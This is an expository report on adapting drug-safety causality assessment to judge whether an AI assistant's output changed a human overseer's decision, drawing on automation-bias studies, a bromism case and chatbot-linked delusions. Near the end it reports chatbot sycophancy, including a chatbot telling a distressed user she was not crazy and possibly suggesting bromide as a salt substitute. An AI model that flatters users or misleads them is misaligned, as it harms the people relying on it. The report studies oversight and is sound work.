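# Using drug-safety causality assessment to judge whether an AI assistant changed a human decision

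## Judging whether a drug, or an AI assistant, caused one particular event

In drug safety, causality assessment means judging whether a medicine caused a harm that followed it. It is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for adverse effects after they reach patients. Large studies can often show that a drug raises the risk of an illness. A doctor or regulator assessing a report about one patient has a harder problem, because that patient might have fallen ill without the drug. Since about 1980, specialists have built structured methods for such cases. They consider the timing, what happened when the patient stopped the drug or took it again, and what else could have caused the illness.

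A similar problem arises when someone makes a decision after seeing an AI system's advice. For example, a radiologist may read a scan with the software's finding beside it, or an engineer may approve a code change after reading an AI-written summary. The overseer is the person who makes the decision, and the assistant is the AI system whose output the overseer sees first. The unaided judgment is what the overseer decides, or would have decided, without that output. A decision change is a difference between the unaided judgment and the overseer's judgment after seeing the output. Several authors have proposed parts of a method similar to drug causality assessment for detecting such changes, but nobody has validated a complete one.

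### Events, reactions and two different questions

Drug regulators distinguish adverse events from adverse reactions. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who received a medicine, whether or not the medicine had anything to do with it. A patient who starts a new pill and then breaks a leg on the ice has had an adverse event. An adverse reaction is a harmful, unintended response to the medicine, and "response" here requires only a reasonable possibility of a causal link. When a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, the agency treats it as a suspected reaction even if the sender leaves open whether the medicine caused it, because reporting it implies a suspicion.

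For AI advice, the counterpart of an adverse event is a decision that agrees with a recommendation the overseer saw beforehand. Such decisions are easy to find, but saying that the recommendation changed the decision is a causal claim, which agreement alone does not support.

The second distinction is between whether a product can cause an event and whether it did in a particular case. WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019), a manual for people who review suspected vaccine injuries, calls these questions "Can it?" and "Did it?". Epidemiological studies answer the first by comparing rates in populations. The manual's example is RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States in 1998. Clinical trials had found no statistically significant serious harm, but some vaccinated infants then developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction.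 Investigators found a raised risk in vaccinated infants under 12 months, and in October 1999 the US advisory committee stopped recommending the vaccine. The vaccine could therefore cause intussusception, but whether it had done so in a given infant was still uncertain, since unvaccinated infants develop it too.

In the WHO scheme, a clear finding that a drug causes an event in the population is consistent with causation in an individual case, and a strong finding that it does not counts against causation. If the population question is open, the individual case usually ends up indeterminate. WHO warns that even when the population finding is a clear yes, reviewers often cannot establish a definite cause for one event. Sometimes they can, as when a patient develops meningitis after a live mumps vaccine and a laboratory isolates the vaccine strain from the spinal fluid. *Delays in the post-marketing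 withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed* counts a death within minutes of an injection among the cases where the cause is self-evident without a laboratory test. A person's decision to approve or reject something rarely comes with comparable evidence of what caused it.

### What a reviewer looks for in one patient

*Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, a study in a Brazilian public hospital, compared ten published procedures for judging single cases. All ten used the same five criteria: plausible timing, earlier published descriptions of the effect, alternative causes, improvement after the drug is withdrawn, and return of the event after re-exposure. Dechallenge means withdrawing the suspected drug to see whether the event goes away, and rechallenge means giving it again to see whether the event comes back.

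*Isolated Lip Angioedema Associated With Spironolactone* shows most of these in a real patient. The patient started taking spironolactone, a diuretic, and then developed a swollen lip. The patient stopped the drug, and by day 14 the swelling had gone completely, with no later episodes. The doctors found no other cause and knew of no conclusive earlier reports of the reaction. They did not try a rechallenge, because a second swelling might have blocked the airway. The case scored 6, or "probable", on the Naranjo scale, a ten-question assessment from 1981 with scores from −4 to +13.

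Timing can rule a drug out more firmly than it can rule one in. The exposure has to come before the event, and Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, add that the interval must fit the drug. A drug that the body clears quickly is not a plausible cause of an event several weeks after the last dose. They rate a positive dechallenge well below a positive rechallenge, since some conditions come and go by themselves. If the doctor also treats the symptom, nobody can tell whether the treatment or stopping the drug ended it.

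Rechallenge is among the strongest evidence available if the diagnosis is sound. WHO cites a patient who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, three times, each within weeks of a tetanus vaccination. Coincidence could easily explain one such episode but is a much less likely explanation for three.

Looking for other causes resembles ordinary diagnosis, and it can go wrong in two ways. A risk factor in the patient's history may not have contributed to this particular event. Also, some apparent alternative causes are steps by which the drug produces the harm. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a heart attack in a patient with high blood pressure. If the suspected drug raises blood pressure, the high blood pressure is not an alternative explanation to the drug.

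### Three ways of reaching a verdict

Reviewers who agree on what evidence to look for still have to combine it into a judgment. A 2008 review, cited in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), counted 34 methods for assessing whether a drug caused an adverse reaction and sorted them into expert judgment, algorithms and probabilistic methods.

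In expert judgment, a specialist reads the whole case and picks a category. The usual framework is the WHO-UMC system, which WHO developed with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC). UMC's *Clinical assessment* page describes it as a practical tool for single case reports. Four of its six categories run from "certain" down to "unlikely", and the other two are for cases with too little information. According to *Beta Blocker Toxicity at Therapeutic Doses*, "probable" requires reasonable timing, no likely alternative cause and a reasonable response to withdrawal, but does not require rechallenge. The swollen lip would fit this category. If disease or another drug could also explain the event, the category drops to "possible".

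The algorithms are scored questionnaires, such as Naranjo's, or flowcharts. They exist largely because specialists who judge without a structure can disagree widely (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011, *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool*). Fixed questions do not always reduce this disagreement. Gallagher and colleagues built a flowchart and reached a kappa of 0.6 with it on new cases (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When Mouton and colleagues gave the flowchart to four other raters, kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the looser WHO-UMC categories on the same 48 cases.

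Probabilistic methods start from how likely the drug was to be the cause before anyone looked at the details, and then update on those details by Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the drug caused the event, divided by its probability if something else did. In an invented example like the swollen lip case, the prior odds that the drug was the cause are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Swelling disappears within two weeks of stopping the drug in 90% of drug-caused cases and 60% of others. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, which raises the odds to 1 to 2 and the probability to only 33%. A successful dechallenge raises the probability very little when the event would probably have gone away anyway.

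Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, report practical experience with a tool of this family, an expert-defined Bayesian network. In their work AI helps to assess drugs, a practice that *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* aims to map. This report considers the reverse, using drug-assessment methods to judge the influence of AI.

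### The decision nobody observes

All three families are used to judge whether the drug caused the event. WHO defines a direct cause as a factor without which the effect would not have occurred. Saying that spironolactone caused the swelling therefore means that the same patient, at the same time, would not have had the swelling without the drug. That alternative course of events, which did not take place, is called the counterfactual.

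Suppose an engineer must approve or reject a code change, and an AI assistant recommends approval. Let Y(1) be the decision the engineer would make after seeing the recommendation, and Y(0) the decision the same engineer would make on the same code change without seeing it. Y(1) and Y(0) are called potential decisions, and the assistant changed the decision if they differ. Since each can be either approve or reject, there are four possible combinations.

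| Y(0): output hidden | Y(1): output shown | Decision change |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | none |
| reject | reject | none |
| reject | approve | yes, toward the advice |
| approve | reject | yes, away from the advice |

Suppose the engineer saw the recommendation and approved the change. That rules out the second and fourth rows. The first and third both fit this record, even though the assistant made no difference to the decision in one and reversed it in the other. More detail about the approval does not help, because we would need to know Y(0), the decision without the recommendation, and we cannot observe that in a case where the engineer saw the recommendation.

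Any substitute for observing what the engineer would have decided without the output requires an assumption. The engineer could write down a judgment before the output appears, but might have reconsidered a minute later without prompting. Another engineer could review the same change unaided, but is a different person. The first engineer could review it again next month with the output hidden, but may remember the advice. Dechallenge and rechallenge make a similar substitution, using the patient a few weeks later to stand in for the patient as they would have been without the drug. This works tolerably well when the body returns to its earlier state, but it is less clear that a person returns to their earlier state of mind after reading a persuasive argument.

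Under the definition, a decision can also have more than one cause. Suppose the engineer would have rejected the change when fresh, and approved it only because the advice arrived at the end of a long shift. Removing either the advice or the fatigue would have led to a rejection, so the advice is a cause even though the fatigue is one too. Now suppose a colleague was about to make the same recommendation and the engineer would have followed it. Then Y(0) is also an approval, and there was no decision change, even if the engineer relied only on the assistant.

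### From drugs to algorithms, and from algorithms to people

The idea of borrowing from drug safety goes back to Peter Embí, a physician and specialist in health informatics. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does healthcare need an algorithmovigilance movement*, Embí recalls suggesting "something akin to pharmacovigilance, namely algorithmovigilance" when a research meeting in Portland, Oregon, discussed how to deal with unintended consequences of machine learning. The word was in public use by December 2019, when Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019) reported on a panel that included Embí, then the institute's president. A 2021 commentary by Embí in *JAMA Network Open* brought the word into the medical literature. The definition, which Embí (2024) repeated to a US federal advisory committee, covers the methods for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing adverse effects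 of algorithms in health care.

According to the Regenstrief Institute, Embí was already arguing for surveillance of algorithms in 2021, partly because their performance changes with "different human-computer interactions". But this concern is about how well a tool performs across many uses, and it leaves open how to investigate a single decision.

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI versions of five drug-safety practices: evaluation after approval, case reports, standardized data, causality assessment and the publication of known harms. A report of an "adverse AI-system reaction" would record the software version, the data processing, the sequence of events and the work environment. Patients, clinicians and developers could all file one. For causality assessment, the paper adapts dechallenge and rechallenge into two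 kinds of test. In a reproducibility test, investigators recreate the conditions of the error to see whether it happens again, then vary them to look for similar errors. In an ablation study, they remove or disable parts of the system one at a time to find the part responsible.

Suppose software marks an X-ray as normal, a doctor sends the patient home, and the patient turns out to have a fracture. Engineers run the image through the same version of the software and get the same wrong answer. When they switch off a step that compresses the image, the software flags the fracture. This is good evidence that the compression step caused the wrong output, but it doesn't show whether that output changed the doctor's decision. The doctor may have seen the fracture and then dismissed it because the software disagreed, or may have missed it before looking at the software's result. The engineers' tests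 would give the same results in either case.

In a dechallenge, the doctor withdraws the drug from the person who had the reaction, whereas in an ablation study the engineer removes a component from the product and leaves out the person whose decision may have changed. This is closer to investigating what WHO treats as a separate category, a reaction due to a quality defect in the vaccine. It is worth doing, and it also helps establish what the overseer was exposed to. Balendran and colleagues list "human interpretation" among the components that an ablation study might single out, along with acquisition devices and preprocessing software. But they do not describe how to remove it, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so without finding out what the person would have decided unaided.

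Angioni and Di Bello (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, focus on changes in the clinician's reasoning rather than faults in the software. They separate technical surveillance, which checks whether the system works, from what they call cognitive algovigilance, which tracks how the system affects the people who use it. They find the analogy with drugs "useful but limited", because drugs mainly produce biological harms while an AI system may alter how a professional reasons, checks and trusts. They propose counting each "cognitive adverse event", a measurable AI-mediated change that makes a poor decision more likely. Such an event can occur even when the output is correct, and ablation would not find it because there is no fault in the software to locate.

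Angioni and Di Bello give the example of a patient with atypical chest pain, indigestion and mild breathlessness. Before consulting the AI, the clinician is considering reflux, anxiety and an atypical heart problem. The AI produces a fluent answer about reflux and anxiety. The clinician never formally rejects the heart problem but stops acting on it and puts off the electrocardiogram. Angioni and Di Bello would detect this by comparing the clinician's list of diagnoses before and after the AI's answer.

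That comparison does examine the clinician, and it includes a record of what the clinician thought beforehand, which the engineers' tests cannot provide. But that record does not establish Y(0). A clinician with three diagnoses in mind has not yet decided whether to order the electrocardiogram, and might have put it off without any AI, perhaps because the patient looked well. Angioni and Di Bello describe their work as conceptual and present no data. They expect attribution to be difficult because the model, the interface, the user's expertise and workplace pressures all act together.

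## What counts as a changed decision

A reviewer investigating a drug reaction usually starts from something visible, such as a rash or an abnormal blood test. A change in someone's judgment often leaves no visible sign. Angioni and Di Bello propose the concept of a "cognitive adverse event" in an attempt to define such changes precisely enough to report and count them.

### The cognitive adverse event

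The full definition requires that interaction with an AI system "induced or facilitated" the change for the worse in the clinician's decision-making. Angioni and Di Bello require five elements. In their chest-pain example, a clinician puts off an electrocardiogram after reading an AI answer about reflux and anxiety. This example meets some of the elements more easily than others.

| Required element | In the chest-pain example |
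|---|---|
| Exposure to an AI output | Present: the clinician read the answer |
| A documentable change from earlier reasoning or from a plausible baseline | Present only if a record exists of what the clinician meant to do before reading it |
| Clinical relevance | Present: the delay could matter a great deal if the heart is the cause |
| Attribution to the interaction between human and AI | Open: the clinician might have put off the test anyway |
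| Reversibility, a near miss, potential harm or actual harm | Present: the error comes to light only later |

The documentable change is hard to show because all three of the clinician's diagnoses were still formally possible after the AI's answer, so lists from before and after it could be identical. Angioni and Di Bello allow for this by also checking whether a dangerous diagnosis still leads to any action. But that check requires a record of what the clinician intended to do before seeing the answer. If the clinician had written "order an electrocardiogram" and then put it off, a reviewer would have a change to investigate.

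Angioni and Di Bello grade these events on four levels. In a CAE-I, the clinician notices the distortion or quickly corrects it, and the decision stays substantially the same. A CAE-II is a changed decision that someone catches before carrying it out. A CAE-III is an error or omission that harms the patient or could do so, such as the postponed electrocardiogram. In a CAE-IV, a team or process has come to depend on the AI, which can't be shown from a single decision. For example, team members may increasingly stop producing their own lists of diagnoses. The levels grade severity, which is separate from causality in drug safety, so the causal evidence may be weaker for a CAE-III than for a CAE-I.

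The attribution requirement is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use these events as evidence. Drug regulators can record an adverse event without deciding what caused it. A change in reasoning is a cognitive adverse event only if the interaction with the AI induced or facilitated it, so despite its name it corresponds to an adverse reaction. A hospital might log 40 cognitive adverse events in a year and conclude that its AI system changes clinicians' decisions. If the reviewers applied the definition properly, they had already judged that the AI contributed to each change, so the total is not further evidence that it did. If they instead logged every change that followed an AI answer, the causes of those 40 changes are still unknown.

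The word "facilitated" weakens the definition further. An AI answer may make it easier for a clinician to put off a test they would have put off anyway. The answer seems to have facilitated the delay, but it is not a cause under WHO's definition. The definition that uses "facilitated" also leaves out every change for the better, although correcting a mistake changes a decision as much as introducing one.

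A more neutral starting point is a recorded change, which means that the overseer recorded a different judgment after seeing the output than before. Anyone with access to the log can confirm this without knowing why the judgment changed or whether it improved. A decision change is a stronger claim, because it means that the final judgment differs from Y(0), the decision the overseer would have made without the output.

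### Reversals, smaller shifts and decisions that stay the same

The easiest recorded change to spot is a reversal, such as a move from "reject" to "approve". For numerical judgments, someone has to choose a threshold that separates one decision from another. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI prediction after a two-week break. To count reversals, the researchers used a threshold of 25%, the share of tumor cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In about 7% of the aided estimates, the expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction also fell.

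Experts can also move toward the AI without crossing any threshold. A common measure of such partial shifts is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the advice completely. In an invented example, one pathologist estimates 60%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 50%. Another starts at 28%, sees 20% and settles on 24%. Both have a weight of 0.5 because they moved halfway to the prediction, but only the second crossed the 25% threshold. When the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

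Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression to all the estimates and found that the AI's prediction counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. This may well overstate the AI's influence, because no expert repeated the task without AI. Someone who looks at the same tissue a second time may get closer to the true value unaided, and if the AI's prediction is also close to that value, the expert will appear to have moved toward the AI.

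Confidence can also change, whether or not the decision does. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, compared general practitioners' decisions about skin lesions before and after they saw fictitious AI information. When the information was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. These are group averages, so we can't tell from them how confidence changed among doctors who kept their original diagnosis. Such a change could matter because, for example, an engineer who goes from 55% to 90% sure that a code change is safe would choose "approve" both times but might now skip the second opinion that would have caught a bug.

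Angioni and Di Bello are most concerned with what they call AI-induced diagnostic narrowing, in which rare but dangerous diagnoses stop influencing what the clinician does, although nobody has ruled them out. Good diagnosis also narrows the options, so they count the narrowing only when it is premature, inappropriate or poorly verified. A reviewer would need the clinical facts to judge that. Something similar could happen in software review. An engineer who is worried about speed, permissions and data loss reads a summary that covers only speed, and then checks only speed. The engineer may approve the change, as might have happened anyway, but after a much less thorough review.

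Sometimes the assistant leads a person not to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users of automated systems act on incorrect advice and also overlook problems that a system fails to flag. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking at those cases.

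That fall is visible only because the readers had already interpreted the same cases unaided. In a clinic where the AI's result is on screen from the start, a reader who misses such a cancer records a normal mammogram, in agreement with the AI, and nobody sees a judgment change.

Even an earlier record doesn't always reveal a changed decision. Suppose an engineer records "approve" but intends to run one more test, which would fail. The assistant's summary also favors approval, so the engineer drops the test. Without the summary, the engineer would have run the test and switched to "reject", so Y(0) and Y(1) differ, but the log contains "approve" both before and after the summary. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision and the AI's advice already agree, and this example shows one reason why. Hidden changes like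 this also limit any method modeled on drug causality assessment, because a case review starts when somebody notices an event.

### Recording a judgment before the output appears

Staged disclosure means recording the overseer's own judgment before showing the assistant's output. In Angioni and Di Bello's version, the software briefly holds back the AI's answer and asks the clinician for a short response, such as a leading diagnosis, a diagnosis not to be missed, a level of confidence or an intended action. It then shows the answer so that the two can be compared. The type of response requested limits which changes a reviewer can detect later. A leading diagnosis is enough to detect a reversal, but detecting a shift in confidence requires a confidence rating, and the chest-pain case requires the intended action.

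A judgment that the overseer records only after seeing the assistant's output can't serve as the baseline, because it is already Y(1), the decision made with the output. Asking afterwards "What would you have decided on your own?" doesn't solve this, because the overseer has already read the assistant's argument. The overseer may remember correctly, but there is no earlier record to check the memory against.

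Without a baseline, reviewers are likely to treat agreement with the AI as evidence that it changed the decision. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study, shows why this is unreliable. In aided consultations where the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). In unaided consultations, the AI's suggestions were hidden from physicians, who still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of the 47 cases where the AI was wrong (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. The study interprets the 29 matching errors as adoption of the AI's suggestion, but the physicians would probably have made many of them anyway, since a confusing case can lead a doctor and an AI to the same mistake independently.

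Researchers studying AI advice now often record people's first judgment before showing them the advice. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of over 100 papers, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) listed seven studies that did this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Raees and Papangelis selected studies that measured whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and several common measures of this need a first answer. They point out that when people see the advice immediately, researchers can't measure whether they switched. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), a theoretical paper, defines reliance in a way that assumes researchers know what the person predicted before seeing the AI's prediction.

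However, giving a first answer can affect what people do next. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's results together with the image. The second recorded provisional answers, then saw the results and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%.

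The group that answered first revised only 70 of its 10,560 answers, which corresponds to about 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people find it hard to reverse their decisions. If that happened here, staged disclosure measures an assistant's influence on someone who has already committed to an answer, and may understate its influence on someone who sees the output immediately. With 11 radiologists in one group and 8 in the other, the study is too small to estimate the size of this effect precisely.

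### Eight combinations in a study of knee scans

Researchers can avoid asking for two answers in one sitting by collecting the unaided judgment on another day. Wang, Ding and colleagues did this with knee MRI scans in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (*Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, October 2023). The AI was an image classifier, old by today's standards, that detected tears of the anterior cruciate ligament. Its accuracy matters less here than the study's design, which let the researchers classify every pair of unaided and AI-assisted readings.

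Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed the same 200 scans twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence on screen and once with both hidden. The researchers randomized the order of the rounds and left a 14-day washout between them to let the effect of the first wear off. This produced 8,000 pairs of readings. The clinicians' average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

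For each pair, Wang and colleagues checked whether the AI, the unaided clinician and the aided clinician were right. They labeled a pair "correcting" if the clinician was wrong alone but right with a correct AI, and "misleading" if the clinician was right alone but wrong with an incorrect AI. All other pairs were "null".

| AI's answer | Unaided answer | Aided answer | Label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
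| right | right | right | null | 79.9% |
| right | right | wrong | null | 0.3% |
| right | wrong | right | correcting | 10.4% |
| right | wrong | wrong | null | 0.3% |
| wrong | right | right | null | 5.3% |
| wrong | right | wrong | misleading | 1.7% |
| wrong | wrong | right | null | 0.8% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | null | 1.3% |

There were 833 correcting events and 132 misleading ones, so a definition restricted to harmful changes, like that of the cognitive adverse event, would have left out 86% of the events. Asking the clinicians would not have uncovered the misleading events, because those the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

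"Correcting" and "misleading" are causal words, but the table contains only combinations of right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues define a misleading event as one in which a wrong AI diagnosis misled the clinician's "original" correct diagnosis. Clinicians who started with the AI, however, did their unaided reading two weeks after the aided one. That reading shows what they thought without the AI on screen, possibly with some memory of its diagnosis.

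Clinicians also changed their answers in ways that the AI's advice does not explain. In 0.3% of pairs, a clinician was right alone and wrong with a correct AI, and in 0.8% a clinician was wrong alone and right with an incorrect AI. Distrust of the AI could account for some of these changes, as could ordinary inconsistency, because people who read the same scan twice do not always give the same answer. Inconsistency probably also caused some of the correcting and misleading events. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of endoscopists, also reports changes against the AI's advice, with experts more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer that the AI supported.

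Still, inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain the pattern in the knee study. When the unaided clinician was right, the clinician's aided answer was wrong in about 0.4% of pairs where the AI was right and about 24% of pairs where the AI was wrong. Part of this gap may arise because clinicians are less consistent on the scans the AI gets wrong. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the AI misled clinicians in a good share of that 24%, though we can't tell in which pairs.

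Some changes also don't show up in the table. Clinicians could choose between "normal", "rupture", "mucoid degeneration" (another ligament condition) and "uncertainty". If the ligament was torn and a clinician chose "uncertainty" when working alone but "normal" with the AI, both answers were wrong and the pair counted as null. Someone investigating the AI's influence would want to know about that switch.

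Other researchers sort the same eight combinations differently. Raees and Papangelis describe three naming schemes, which differ even on the case where the person's initial answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are all right. One scheme labels this "appropriate reliance", another labels it "beneficial reliance", and the third has no label for it. Leaving it unlabeled seems best, because a person who was already right may not have relied on the AI at all. In the knee study, nearly 80% of all pairs were of this kind.

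### One software change, minute by minute

The following invented case is detailed enough to try drug-safety methods on a single decision. An overseer reviews a proposed software change and records "block" at 10:02. At 10:04 the overseer opens the assistant's summary, which describes the change as safe. At 10:06 a colleague reports that the tests have passed, and at 10:09 the overseer approves the change. Two weeks later, the overseer reviews the change again with the summary hidden and chooses "block". The logs also contain two similar reversals from the month before.

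The overseer's recorded judgment changed from "block" at 10:02 to "approve" at 10:09. The overseer entered the first judgment two minutes before opening the summary, so a reviewer does not have to rely on anyone's memory for the baseline. But the single word "block" could mean a firm objection or a cautious default while the tests were still running. A confidence rating or a short list of concerns would have helped to distinguish the two.

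If we extend Angioni and Di Bello's definition from clinics to software, the case has an exposure and a documented change, but it is not yet a cognitive adverse event. Nobody has established that the approval was a worse decision than the block, and the colleague's message, which arrived between the summary and the approval, could explain the reversal by itself.

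## What the order of events can show

In the software case, the assistant's summary (10:04) and the colleague's message (10:06) both came early enough to have caused the reversal. Drug reviewers often face this problem because many patients take several medicines at once. Some of their methods assign a numerical weight to timing.

One of these methods, RUCAM, scores suspected liver injuries. According to *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury*, a drug earns two points if the injury began between 5 and 90 days after the first dose, and one point if it began earlier or later. In *Acute liver injury linked to an adulterated weight-loss product*, the patient's symptoms began on day 5, so timing supplied two of the nine points that made the link "highly probable", though two points alone would have made it "unlikely". If the patient was also taking a second drug, the suspected drug loses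 at least one point when the second drug's timing fits too, and none when it doesn't.

Similarly, in the software case, if the overseer had typed a note at 10:05 saying "looks safe after all", the colleague's message could not explain the change of mind, and the summary would be a more likely cause.

A plausible delay for one drug may be implausible for another. For myoclonus, a sudden jerking of the muscles, *Sex-specific pharmacovigilance signals and time-to-onset patterns of drug-related myoclonus and epileptic seizures* gives a median delay of 16.5 days with pregabalin and 214 days with lamotrigine. Researchers can also set strict limits on the delay. *Genome-wide association study of Stevens-Johnson Syndrome and Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis in Europe* counted the gout drug allopurinol as a potential cause of a severe skin reaction only if the patient had taken it 4 to 10 days before the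 illness began and had started it no more than 42 days before. The researchers accepted that this rule might miss some reactions that allopurinol had caused.

Advice has no established window of this kind. Angioni and Di Bello list "time-to-second-thought" among their candidate measures, none of them validated, and treat immediate adoption of a fluent answer as a warning sign. But an overseer who approves within seconds may have trusted the summary too much or decided before it appeared.

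### What timestamps can rule out

If the overseer had recorded a final decision at 10:02 and first seen the summary at 10:04, the summary could not have caused that decision unless the overseer had learned its content earlier, such as from a notification preview or a colleague who had read it.

The opposite order proves much less, because people usually consult an assistant before they decide. If the software always displays the summary before it accepts a decision, the summary comes first whether or not it changed the decision. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the order of events doesn't alter the odds that the summary changed the decision.

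### Proof that someone read the output

A log can show that the summary was on the overseer's screen. It is harder to establish whether the overseer read it, because there is no equivalent of measuring a drug in the blood. Scrolling and time on screen provide a little evidence. Someone who approves three seconds after a 600-word summary appears can't have read all of it, but may have seen the word "safe" in the first line.

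Often there is no log, and a reviewer looking into a decision may not know that the person consulted an assistant. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey of people aged 12 to 21 in which 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody they had done so.

If the decision repeats something found only in the output, that is better evidence that the overseer read it. Suppose the summary gives the code's limit on retrying a failed payment as three, the real limit is five, and the overseer's approval note also gives three. The correct number would prove little, because the overseer could have found it in the code. An arbitrary mistake is stronger evidence, but people can make the same mistake independently if the material makes that mistake likely, as the physicians did when they often gave the AI's wrong diagnosis without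 seeing it.

Such a trace shows that the overseer read and used the summary. It is weaker evidence that the summary changed the decision, because an overseer who had already decided to approve might copy a convenient sentence into the note.

### The man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department saying that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating. As he improved, he told the doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT and then, for three months, replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online.

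This account contains two causal claims. The first, that bromide made him ill, is supported by strong evidence. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3, and his symptoms improved over three weeks of treatment in hospital.

The second claim is that ChatGPT led him to take the bromide. The doctors had no conversation log and wrote that they would never know exactly what output he had received. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. The man recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning.

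The doctors' test helps answer WHO's "Can it?" question, because it showed that the chatbot could produce such an answer. It is much weaker evidence of what the man saw, since his wording and earlier messages would have affected the reply. The question the doctors describe asking doesn't mention food, and we don't know whether his did.

The man had read about the harms of table salt and was surprised to find advice only on cutting sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. The plan to avoid chloride therefore seems to have come from his own reading, and the chatbot may have supplied only the substitute, sodium bromide. That idea also exists elsewhere, since *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, describes the compound as tasting very like common salt and suitable for replacing it in food.

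ChatGPT is still a plausible source, because the man named it. But without the log, nobody can check whether it recommended eating bromide or warned against it. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* nevertheless states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, and describes the doctors' test as a question about diet.

### When the doubt comes before the advice

In reverse causation, the supposed effect, or an early stage of it, leads to the exposure. A patient with undiagnosed stomach cancer may take antacids for its first pains, so the antacids come before the diagnosis without having caused the cancer.

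An assistant can also appear to change decisions if overseers consult it when they are already wavering. In an invented example, wavering engineers reverse 30% of their first decisions and confident engineers reverse 2%, whatever they read. Only the wavering engineers open the assistant's summary. The log will show reversals in 30% of cases with the summary and 2% without it, even though the summary has no effect.

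People can also steer an assistant toward the answer they favor. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites research suggesting that chatbots become more sycophantic (too ready to agree) when users state a belief with more certainty and in the first person. An engineer who types "I'm sure this is safe, right?" may mostly get their own opinion back. A reviewer therefore needs the overseer's prompts as well as the assistant's output.

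### The dispute over chatbots and delusions

Some reports of delusions in chatbot users include a record of the conversation, which reviewers usually lack. However, these reports concern illness rather than an overseer's decisions.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *"You're Not Crazy"*, describe a 26-year-old woman who was taking a prescription stimulant and had not slept for 36 hours. She began using ChatGPT, partly to find out whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him. She kept going, gave it more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It later mentioned "digital resurrection tools" and told her she wasn't crazy, and within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital.

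She was already searching for her brother and short of sleep before the chatbot encouraged her, so its encouragement did not start either. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped her delusions form. That is plausible, but the logs can't show whether she would have become ill that night without it. Pierre and colleagues also report that she had a second episode three months later, largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

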